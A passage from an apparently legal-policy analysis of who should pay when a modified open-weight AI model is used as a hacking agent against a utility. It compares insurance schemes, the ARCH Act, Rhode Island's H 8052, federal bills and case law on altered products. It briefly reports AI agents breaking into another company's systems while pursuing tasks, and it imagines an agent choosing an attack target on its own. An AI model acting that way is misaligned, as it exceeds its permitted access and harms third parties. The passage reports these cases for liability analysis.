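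The cap is hard to set because the richest developers have far more money than insurers could cover. Trout estimated in 2025 that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. A cap low enough for insurers to cover in full would be far below what these companies could pay, and would weaken their reasons to prevent the largest disasters. If the cap were higher than their assets, insurers could cover only a small part of it. Trout concedes that a cap could make companies less careful, but expects the effect to be small if the cap is high enough.

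These figures also changed Trout's view of why insurance matters. In 2024 he treated developers' inability to pay as a central problem, but by 2025 he considered it mainly a problem for start-ups (the largest of which have since become much more valuable). For the industry as a whole, he now gives at least as much weight to the race for market share, overconfidence and underinvestment in safety research. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, D's wealth matters a lot for compensating victims, but the threat of losing it may do less for safety than one would expect from the simple arithmetic.

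### Whether the developer is a supplier or an operator

Nuclear law moves liability from the supplier to the operator, whereas Trout's proposal moves it from the businesses that adapt and run a model to the company that supplied it. The Harvard report's argument, that suppliers lose control on delivery, would protect the developer of an open-weight model and make M or U liable.

The mismatch matters less for a hosted model. D designed the model, as a manufacturer designs a reactor, but D also runs it. If M builds its agent on D's hosted model, D is in many ways both supplier and operator, although M also operates part of the system because it chooses the agent's tools, instructions and customers.

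When the original developer releases a model's weights openly, it resembles only the supplier, because it gives up control of the model on release. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a manufacturer that gave complete reactors to anyone who asked and kept no record of who took them.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws a different lesson from nuclear law. It notes that nuclear operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to put adequate security in place, and concludes that AI companies should stay responsible for harm from their models even when other people misuse them. This reasoning fits well if someone steals the weights from a poorly guarded server, or if a customer trains the safeguards out of a hosted model and D fails to notice. It fits open release less well, because nobody had to get past D's security.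 One could reasonably answer that D chose to give up control and shouldn't escape liability by doing so, but nuclear law offers little help with that argument because reactor manufacturers don't release reactors freely to the public.

A better defence of channeling liability to D is practical. Nuclear law could choose the operator because a government agency licenses every plant and requires its operator to have insurance. Nobody licenses M, and the government may not know who has downloaded an open model until something goes wrong. D is easier to find and can pay. Trout (2024) stresses in a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, that his scheme needs a small number of well-informed companies with plenty of money, which describes frontier developers much better than modifiers. The nuclear precedent supports choosing a party in advance, but the government could also require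 the party in control of a nuclear plant to insure itself. With open weights, a legislature has to decide whether control or the ability to require insurance matters more.

### How an exclusive rule would treat modifiers

Trout uses the American nuclear industry as his model, but his exclusive rule is closer to the Paris and Vienna conventions. A rule modelled on the Price-Anderson Act would let the utility sue M, with D's insurance paying the damages. Under Trout's rule, the utility couldn't sue M, even if M had deliberately removed every safeguard.

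Trout does not discuss whether D could recover the money from M. If a statute copied the conventions' limits on recourse, D could recover from U, who meant to cause the damage. D could recover from M only if M had expressly accepted the risk in a contract. D could put such a term in the model's licence, but a claim against M would be worth at most $20 million.

An exclusive rule could also work badly when the modifier is richer than the developer. If a small laboratory released an open model and a trillion-dollar company turned it into a dangerous agent, the victims could sue only the laboratory. Trout limits this problem by applying his rule to frontier developers and requiring them to have insurance, but a developer in another country might ignore the requirement. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot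 on an open American model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability is relatively clear, while the American developer's is unsettled. An exclusive rule would prevent victims from suing the local company, which is the defendant they could most easily reach.

### What insurers will cover

M can pay only 1 percent of the utility's loss, which is probably the most persuasive reason to make D pay. Requiring M to buy enough insurance would solve this problem without channeling, but M probably couldn't get that much coverage.

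Most insurance for AI accidents is currently unintentional. An insurer may have written a general policy without thinking about AI, so the policy doesn't exclude AI accidents and the premium doesn't account for them. Insurers call this silent cover. According to Trout and colleagues, who include people from insurers, AI companies and universities, silent cover made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so silent cover may well pay for many small accidents.

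Insurers have started to close this gap with exclusions. Trout cites a November 2025 notice that Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Some insurers have also begun to sell cover that names AI. Tran reports that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, is developing such products, and that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbots that make things up. Those losses are very different from the losses in a $2 billion attack on a power company. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure exclusion alone could leave both D and M without cover for U's attack.

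Catastrophe cover would also be expensive. Trout, who talked to insurers, thinks a few specialists might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual price of about 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. (Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent.) He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. A policy that paid up to $300 million would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, and M has $20 million in total.

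M's insurer would also have to consider the risk of a defect in D's model. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the model's supplier, at least while they can't insure such losses. A policy with this exclusion would pay M nothing if the attack resulted from a defect in D's model.

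### Pools and a state backstop

Since insurers probably won't offer enough cover voluntarily, Trout now wants the government to intervene. A few frontier developers would each have to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. They could not use a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would be unlikely to challenge its parent's optimism. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to force insurers into a pool if the developers didn't.

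Trout and colleagues think that explicit AI cover could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes in the low tens of billions, though with difficulty. In their worst case, direct damage is about $100 billion, insurers suddenly withdraw cover, and the resulting slowdown costs the economy several trillion more. The table compares that direct damage and the utility's loss with the money that might be available.

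| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $2 billion loss | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's assets | $20 million | 1% | 0.02% |
| Level above which Trout expects insurers to refuse | $500 million | 25% | 0.5% |
| Trout's proposed compulsory cover | $2 billion | 100% | 2% |
| Most that any company can insure commercially | $20 billion | 100% | 20% |
| D's assets | $50 billion | 100% | 50% |

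In 2024, Trout proposed a compulsory government insurance scheme for losses too large to insure privately. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover its liability for uninsurable disasters. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks that determine the fee. To encourage honesty, the scheme would ask each expert to predict how the others would answer, and pay more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. The fees would help fund safety research.

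Trout's fee would be hard to adjust for modification, because developers pay it when they train a model. In his sample question, experts estimate how likely a given disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so D would pay the same fee whether it kept the model on its own servers or published the weights. The survey would need a separate question about release, and experts would have to guess what modifiers might do.

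Tran objects that state support could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. She finds public money easier to justify for vaccines than for AI, which private companies develop largely for commercial gain and whose benefits are less clearly public. Trout answers that the government already carries the risk, because it can't credibly promise to abandon the victims of a huge disaster or to let a critical industry collapse. He argues that it should therefore charge for that protection in advance.

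That seems right for the very largest disasters, but only if the fees are close to the real cost of the risk. Nuclear operators paid the government a fee based on a plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout expects the worst results from compensation funds that rely on a fixed tax, such as the US oil spill fund, unless they are combined with strict regulation.

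### Who pays for U's attack

The attack on the utility would probably count as a Critical AI Occurrence, because it did $2 billion of damage to critical infrastructure. D would owe the full amount, however careful it had been. If D carried $2 billion of insurance, its insurer would pay the utility, apart from any deductible, and would probably raise D's premium. M would pay nothing, so tort law would give it no reason to check its customers' authorisations.

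If a court would have held D and M jointly and severally liable anyway, D loses only its claim for contribution from M under the exclusive rule. Strict liability makes a much larger difference if D took reasonable care, because under a negligence rule the utility could then collect at most $20 million, all of it from M.

The utility could receive the same $2 billion if D were strictly liable and M remained liable too. The argument for protecting M therefore depends on how much making D solely liable would save in legal costs and insurance premiums, and Trout does not estimate either saving.

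## The case for joint liability along the chain of developers

A legislature could make the original developer strictly liable and still let victims sue everyone else. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a bill of this kind for American states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make the largest developers pay for catastrophes without proof of fault. If several of them had worked on the same model, each would be liable for the whole loss.

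### Which harms and companies the Act covers

The Act applies only to catastrophic harm, which means any one of four results:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would cripple the state's security, economy, public health or safety
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

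The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. A company whose chatbots caused 100 separate deaths in a year could therefore be liable, even though nobody would call any one of them a catastrophe.

Modified models could make these totals hard to predict. If 200 criminals each used a modified copy of D's model to do $6 million of damage in the same year, the damage would total $1.2 billion. That would exceed the property threshold, provided a court treated the copies as one model. The first victims could not know whether strict liability would cover their losses until more people had been harmed.

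The Act defines a frontier developer as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. That threshold is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. A frontier model must work across at least two kinds of mental task, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. It counts even if it gained that ability through later fine-tuning.

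The bill's threshold of more than 10^26 operations applies to the developer's training runs, whichever model caused the harm. Once D has trained one model above the threshold, a much smaller one that it releases later could also be covered. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), instead describes the covered models as ones that were themselves trained above the threshold.

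### How liability runs along the chain

The Act makes all frontier developers in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes the developer of the base model, any frontier developer that substantially fine-tuned or improved it, and any that released the weights. It excludes a developer whose contribution was too remote for any reasonable judge or jury to treat as a proximate cause, one direct enough for the law to count.

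The chain also includes distillation, in which a company trains a new model to imitate an existing model's outputs. This could be harsh on the developer of a hosted model, which might become liable because a competitor copied the model's answers without permission.

Suppose another frontier developer, E, trains D's open model much further before M builds its agent on E's version. The utility could demand the full $2 billion from either D or E. The Act then divides the final cost between them by causal contribution. The court has to consider how much each added to the harmful capability and to the way the model was deployed, and how close each one's work was to the harm. If the court attributed 30 percent to D, D could pay the utility and claim $1.4 billion from E. (How courts could arrive at such percentages is a difficult question in itself.)

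Joint and several liability is less harsh on D here than in the earlier example with M, because a company that can afford such a large training run can probably also afford to repay D.

The Act exempts everyone else, including companies that build products on a model, businesses that deploy it, cloud providers, users and universities. The exemption has no size limit, although the institute presents it as protection for smaller companies. A trillion-dollar company that had never done a large enough training run would be exempt even if it turned D's model into the dangerous agent. Victims could still sue that company under ordinary law, because the exemption covers only claims under the Act.

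### Foreseeable harm from open weights

The Act's general rule makes a frontier developer liable for "all catastrophic harm" that a frontier model causes. But a separate clause on open weights covers only "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from the released model, or from any model derived from it, within five years of release. It isn't clear how the two provisions interact.

If the open-weight clause replaces the general rule, D gets more protection for a model it has released to everyone than for one it keeps on its own servers, because it can argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular modification, and its strict liability ends after five years. If the clause only adds to the general rule, the utility can still sue under the general rule, so these two limits give D very little protection.

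The first reading seems more likely, because courts often let a specific provision override a general one and the institute's summary describes the open-weight rule with both limits. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because courts usually consider foreseeability when deciding proximate cause, so an unforeseeable modification might help D under either reading. Still, the institute could easily settle this by stating which rule applies to open weights.

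The five years start when D releases its weights, not when M modifies the model. If D released its model in January 2027 and M fine-tuned it in January 2031, D would be strictly liable for M's agent for only one year.

### No cap, no compulsory insurance

Unlike nuclear law, the ARCH Act does not cap damages or require developers to carry insurance or contribute to a fund. It caps only the civil penalties that a state's attorney general can seek, at $5 million per violation, and that cap does not apply when the harm involves critical infrastructure. If D's model caused a $200 billion disaster, the victims could collect at most D's $50 billion, and would have to compete with its other creditors for that.

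D could not pass the cost to its customers by contract either. The Act voids any term requiring someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. It also overrides terms that limit victims' claims or send them to arbitration. The institute argues that large developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't properly test or fix the model. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, provides some evidence for this. It reports that one major provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

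The ban on indemnities goes further than the nuclear conventions, which let an operator recover from a supplier that expressly accepted the risk. Read literally, it would even void D's liability insurance, because an insurer is not a frontier developer and agrees by contract to indemnify one. The institute almost certainly did not intend this, and a court would probably avoid that result. But a bill that leaves developers to arrange their own insurance should explicitly exempt insurers from the ban.

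### D, M and U under the Act

The attack on the utility counts as catastrophic harm because it caused $2 billion of property damage. D is in the chain because it trained the base model with more than 10^26 operations and released the weights. M is exempt because it falls far below the threshold. That leaves only D in the chain, so D owes the full $2 billion if the attack was reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years of release.

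M can still be liable for negligence, and U for deliberately causing the damage. This seems to preserve M's reason to check its customers' authorisations, which Trout's exclusive rule would remove. But once D has paid the whole loss, the utility has no reason to sue M, because it can't collect twice. D would want M's $20 million, but the Act gives it a right of contribution only against other frontier developers, so D would have to rely on the state's general contribution rules. If those rules didn't let D recover from M, M would have little more reason to be careful than under an exclusive rule.

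### Weil's argument for strict liability and punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues more generally for holding AI developers strictly liable. Under negligence, a court asks whether the developer skipped a specific precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Weil thinks this is too narrow for advanced AI, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. The most useful precaution might be to wait a year or do much more safety research, and a court is unlikely to call a company negligent for not doing so. A strictly liable developer has to weigh those options itself, because it pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent.

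Strict liability still fails for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it or no court would be left to order payment. Weil proposes punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster adds $1 billion to the expected harm, but the developer would pay almost none of it. To make the developer take that $1 billion into account, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a one in ten chance of happening.

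These probabilities would be guesses, and two experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and here they are a hundred times the compensation. Such damages also deter only a defendant who can pay them. If M's agent caused the smaller accident, a $10 billion award would deter M no more than a $20 million one, so the award would have to be against D. Neither the ARCH Act nor the Rhode Island bill described below provides for such damages.

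### Rhode Island's narrower rule

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), known as H 8052, would also make developers liable however careful they were, and not only for catastrophes. The rule applies when an AI system does something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. But the developer is not liable under this rule if the user, or anyone who fine-tuned, scaffolded or otherwise modified the system, intended the conduct or caused it through negligence.

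The bill targets cases in which an AI system does serious damage even though every human involved was careful. Weil supported a 2025 version, arguing in a statement published by the Rhode Island General Assembly that current law doesn't always hold the companies behind poorly controlled systems accountable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported Weil's warning that, under existing law, nobody might be answerable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

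The table below compares D's strict liability under the two bills in three versions of the invented case, assuming that the attack satisfies the ARCH Act's limits on open weights.

| How the attack happened | D under H 8052 | D under the ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| U ordered it | Not strictly liable | Owes $2 billion |
| M carelessly gave the agent the wrong target | Not strictly liable | Owes $2 billion |
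| The agent chose the target itself, and both M and U took care | Strictly liable | Owes $2 billion |

The third version is realistic. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents, while trying to solve hard tasks, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In that version M could be strictly liable too, because H 8052 (2026) counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) counted only those whose fine-tuning exceeded a set amount of computing power and cost. H 8052 dropped that threshold, so even a hobbyist could be liable without fault.

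H 8052 treats D more fairly than the ARCH Act does when someone else is clearly to blame. But even slight negligence by M that led to the attack would free D from all strict liability. D would try to prove that M was careless, and the utility would have to argue that M was careful, because otherwise it might collect only M's $20 million. The utility could still sue D for ordinary negligence, but would then have to prove what D did wrong.

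Rhode Island has not enacted the bill, and LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists no step after its introduction in February 2026.

### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress proposed national rules in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. None of the proposals had become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright noted that no federal statute yet covered liability for AI agents.

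Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, but Stanciuc's brief description does not cover modified models. If the act had an exception like Rhode Island's, it would not make D strictly liable for U's attack. Without one, D might owe the full $2 billion.

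The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy on 1 October, would base liability on fault, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.

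MeriTalk mentions no separate rule for modifiers. M would probably count as a developer because it built the agent, and it certainly knew the agent could hack. D's position is less clear because it trained the model but did not build the agent. It could also argue that its safeguards were reasonable even though M later removed them.

Another group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, has been negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors. The reported terms include no rule for modifiers, but they would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Depending on the wording, this could block the ARCH Act even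 in a state that had passed it.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader framework on the same day as the CLAIM Act. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* reports that the framework includes legal accountability for foreseeable harms. D and M would then have to argue about what each could have foreseen.

An earlier draft, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, deals with modifiers more directly. It would treat a business that substantially modifies an AI system as a developer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). If both that business and the original developer contributed to a harm, they would be jointly and severally liable. The utility could still collect the $2 billion from D, but M would also be liable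 and could lose everything it has.

None of these proposals will be easy to enact. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in mid-October that Congress was out of session until after the November elections. President Trump has also suggested that existing law is enough. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, but this doesn't settle whether D or M counts as the creator of M's agent.

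### Liability for what a developer cannot control

The main objection to strict liability for original developers is that they would have to pay for things they can't control. TechNet's *HB 8052* (2026), a letter from an association of technology companies to the Rhode Island committee, argues that someone who openly releases a model could be liable for a stranger's modification that they neither knew about nor took part in. TechNet expects this to discourage open release.

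TechNet also claims that developers would have no incentive to invest in safety if they were liable regardless of how careful they were. That seems wrong, because they would still save money by taking any precaution that costs less than the damages it prevents.

The objection about control is much stronger, since courts rarely hold a maker strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. The ARCH Act deals with the legal part of this problem by declaring that the dangerous activity is developing, training and releasing a frontier model, all of which D did control. The Future of Life Institute adds that strict liability would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence about design and training is inside the developer's laboratory.

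This reply works well if D's model could already hack before M modified it, since D could have tested for that ability and kept the model on its own servers. It works less well if M added the ability through its own training, because D's only effective precaution might then have been to withhold the weights from everyone. In that case, strict liability acts mostly as a charge on open release, which D would pay even if its model was quite safe when D released it.

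## The case for holding modifiers to account for their own fault

Under a negligence rule, D and M would each pay only if their own carelessness helped to cause the attack. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends this approach for general-purpose AI models. His view may carry extra weight with judges because he is associate reporter of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and courts often follow the institute's summaries of the law.

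### A carelessly fine-tuned medical model

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its newest model's weights under a commercial agreement. The university carelessly fine-tunes the copy to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may properly be liable, but he finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

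His argument starts from the many uses a general-purpose model can be adapted to. A company that sells a model for reading X-rays can list most of the ways a hospital might alter or misuse it, but the developer of a general model would have to consider tutors, trading systems, chemistry assistants and hacking agents. An insurer pricing the risk would have to do the same. He seems right about the whole range of modifications, but M's was one of the easier ones to predict, because security testing is an obvious use for a model that writes good code.

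The exception for modifiers the developer has reason to suspect is also harder to apply to open weights. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example chose the university and could have asked about its record. D didn't choose M and knew nothing about it, but D could be nearly certain that some of the thousands of people who downloaded its model would be careless or worse. The example doesn't settle whether such general knowledge counts as a reason for suspicion.

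### Uses that benefit other people

Ramakrishnan's other main reason is that a developer earns only part of the value its model creates. Suppose D would earn $50 million from an open release, other people would gain $500 million, and modifiers would cause $100 million of expected harm. The release would be worthwhile overall, but D would lose $50 million under strict liability, so it would not release the weights. Under negligence, D could release them and owe nothing if a court agreed the release was reasonable.

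In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers that the government should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A subsidy of a little over $50 million would make D's release profitable again. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how D trains the model to behave. If a user asks for code that a criminal could misuse, D must pay for any harm the code causes, but gets the same subsidy whether or not the model writes it. Only a subsidy for particular abilities in particular circumstances would fix this, and he doubts that a legislature will create one.

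That reply is stronger for hosted models, because their developers can keep adjusting what the models refuse. Modifiers can remove the refusals from open-weight models, so the developer's main decision is whether to publish the weights, and a government could subsidise publication fairly easily.

Ramakrishnan also opposes a narrower rule that would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous abilities. A model might be able to attack a power grid on its own, find flaws in complex code, or find flaws in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, and he argues that negligence courts already weigh risk. He adds that once many models can hack, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers, though he calls this an open question. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would choose among negligence, products liability, strict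 liability and new legislation, depending on the setting and the type of harm.

### What the original developer would still owe

Some people in the industry would protect original developers much more than Ramakrishnan would. He cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argued in 2024 that liability should attach only to specific products built for particular customers, not to base models. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers owe nothing for foreseeable misuse or modification "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

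Ramakrishnan also thinks a developer can be negligent in deciding to release a model at all, which Weil denies. He points to *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. By the same reasoning, a court could find D negligent for publishing its weights even if D had tested the model as thoroughly as possible. For open weights, this may be the most important part of his argument, because publication is the one decision D can't reverse.

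But D's competitors may have published similar models. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts ask what practice was reasonable, not merely what was common, so D couldn't defend itself just by showing that everyone did the same. They add that voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, could carry legal weight in that decision.

Ramakrishnan doesn't say exactly how much a developer should owe for other people's modifications. He expects that judges will sometimes need to dismiss claims early to protect useful activities, as they did when they ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether customers have valid driving licences. This leaves judges so much discretion that a court following him could either let the utility's claim against D go to a jury or dismiss it early.

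### How courts treat altered products

American courts have decided many cases about people who altered a product and caused an injury. Most of these cases involve machinery, and the rules vary by state. Some of these rules would apply directly to AI models only if courts classified the models as products.

The best precedent for D is probably *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A plastics company cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand was caught in the machine. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for the design if a later modification substantially alters the product and causes the injury, even if the modification was foreseeable. M did much the same as the plastics company if it trained away D's safeguards. The utility would answer with *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), in which the same court let a claim continue against the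 maker of a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to come off. D published its weights so that people could alter them, and removing safeguards takes only modest skill. The comparison with the forklift would be stronger if D's licence allowed modifiers to remove the safeguards than if it forbade them to.

Even in New York, a maker may have to warn about a modification it can foresee. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed the guard, and the court held that the maker could be liable for failing to warn. D could easily give a warning, but it would do almost nothing, since M already knew what it had removed and U wanted a dangerous agent. Many other states go further and let a jury blame the design itself if the maker should have foreseen the change. D would find it very hard to claim that it hadn't foreseen the removal of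 safeguards. It could still argue that no better design existed, because, as Ramakrishnan reports, researchers haven't yet made safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning. The utility would then have to persuade the court that keeping the model hosted was the safer design.

Courts use a different rule for companies that supply parts for someone else's product. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the family of a navy sailor who died of an asbestos-related cancer sued companies that had made valves and pumps for his ship, although the asbestos was in parts made by other companies. California's highest court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or the manufacturer participated substantially in creating the harmful combination. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknowable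 risks of other products that people might use with theirs. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is arguably even stronger for AI.

Under *O'Neil*, the source of the hacking ability would matter more than the safeguards. If M added the ability through its own training, D is in much the same position as the valve maker. If D's model could already break into networks and M only stopped it from refusing, D's product contributed substantially to the harm.

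D would also argue that U's crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, its owner sued several fertiliser makers, claiming that they could have made their products harder to turn into explosives. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, partly because the bombers' actions were a superseding cause. The owner's claim closely resembles the complaint that D's safeguards were too easy to remove. But the bombers had to turn a farm product into something quite different, whereas U used a hacking agent to hack. D would also struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable, given the industry warnings that van der Merwe and colleagues mention.

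No American court appears to have ruled on harm from a model modified by someone other than its developer. The early lawsuits Ramakrishnan lists mostly concern suicides, a killing and other harm involving chatbots that the defendants ran themselves. The nearest ruling may be in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a 14-year-old who killed himself after using the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida also let claims against Google continue, on the theory that Google had supplied a component and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the theory never reached a jury. In any case, D had no such involvement in M's agent.

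### Two bills on substantial modification

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would write some of these rules into federal law. Original developers would be liable for failing to take reasonable care over design or warnings. They would also be strictly liable for a defective model that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, but not for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". A deployer (someone who uses or operates the system) that made such a modification would be liable as a developer.

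A deployer's change counts as a substantial modification only if it was deliberate, it altered the system's purpose, function, design or use, and the original developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. This test could produce odd results for open-weight models. If D's licence lets anyone fine-tune the model for any purpose, M's changes probably wouldn't count, so D couldn't use them as a defence against strict liability. D could forbid hacking agents in its licence, but would have to claim that it hadn't expected anyone to ignore the ban. M would probably be liable either way, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or produces an AI system, and M built the agent.

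The bill is also unclear about how D and M would share the loss. If both contributed to the harm, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. That wording combines two opposite rules, so if D's portion were 25 percent, it might owe only that share, $500 million, or the full $2 billion. A deployer would be liable in place of a bankrupt developer, but the bill has no matching rule for a bankrupt modifier.

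The utility might not be able to sue under the bill, which gives that right to government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. This may be a drafting mistake, since the section on developers' liability refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The utility could still sue under state law, which the bill would mostly leave in place.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. As of late August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it only as introduced.

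Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would likewise hold a substantial modifier liable as a developer. Ramakrishnan cites a law firm's January 2026 summary of the draft, which describes a duty on developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users". The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this duty through its rules. A duty to users might not protect the utility, which never used M's agent. Neither Blackburn's draft nor the AI LEAD Act had become law by early November 2026.

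### When the careless party cannot pay

Suppose D took reasonable care and M did not. The utility can collect M's $20 million but must bear the other $1.98 billion itself. Joint and several liability doesn't help, because D isn't liable for anything. The utility fares worse than it would under any rule that makes D strictly liable, and this is the most serious objection to relying on fault.

Ramakrishnan would treat who was careless and how to help victims as separate questions. He sees a case for a government compensation scheme, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but no reason to make victims win a lawsuit first, or to limit the scheme to harm from AI. He also calls it a radical change, so the utility could hardly count on it. The utility could buy property insurance, though the policy might well exclude an attack of this kind. These are reasons not to make D pay, but for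 now the utility still bears the loss.

He has a better reply on prevention. Shavell showed that a company that could lose everything may take more care under negligence than under strict liability, because care can free it from paying. Ramakrishnan applies this to large developers too, using the example of a company that has $5 billion, could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes. The last column below adds the cost of each programme to the company's expected loss of assets under strict liability.

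| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. On Ramakrishnan's own figures, then, negligence doesn't give the developer enough incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although he describes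 that incentive as significant.

Negligence law could offer another way to deal with modifiers who have little money. D knows that many people who download its model have little to lose and therefore little reason to be careful. A court could treat this as one of the risks that D should have considered before publishing the model. The utility would still collect nothing from D if the release was reasonable, but D would find it harder to show that it was.

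### What would decide the case against D and M

The case against M is fairly simple. M sold an agent that could break into computer systems, and it could have checked its customers' authorisations for $500,000. If it skipped the check, a jury would probably find it careless. U's crime would be a weak defence, because the whole purpose of the check was to stop that kind of crime.

The case against D depends on facts that the invented example has so far left open:

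- Could D's model already attack a real network before M changed it? If M's training added that ability, D has a much better defence.
- Did D test the model with its safeguards removed? Testing only the version that refuses would tell D little about what modifiers would get. (Bad results would also be evidence against D, which gives it a reason not to look.)
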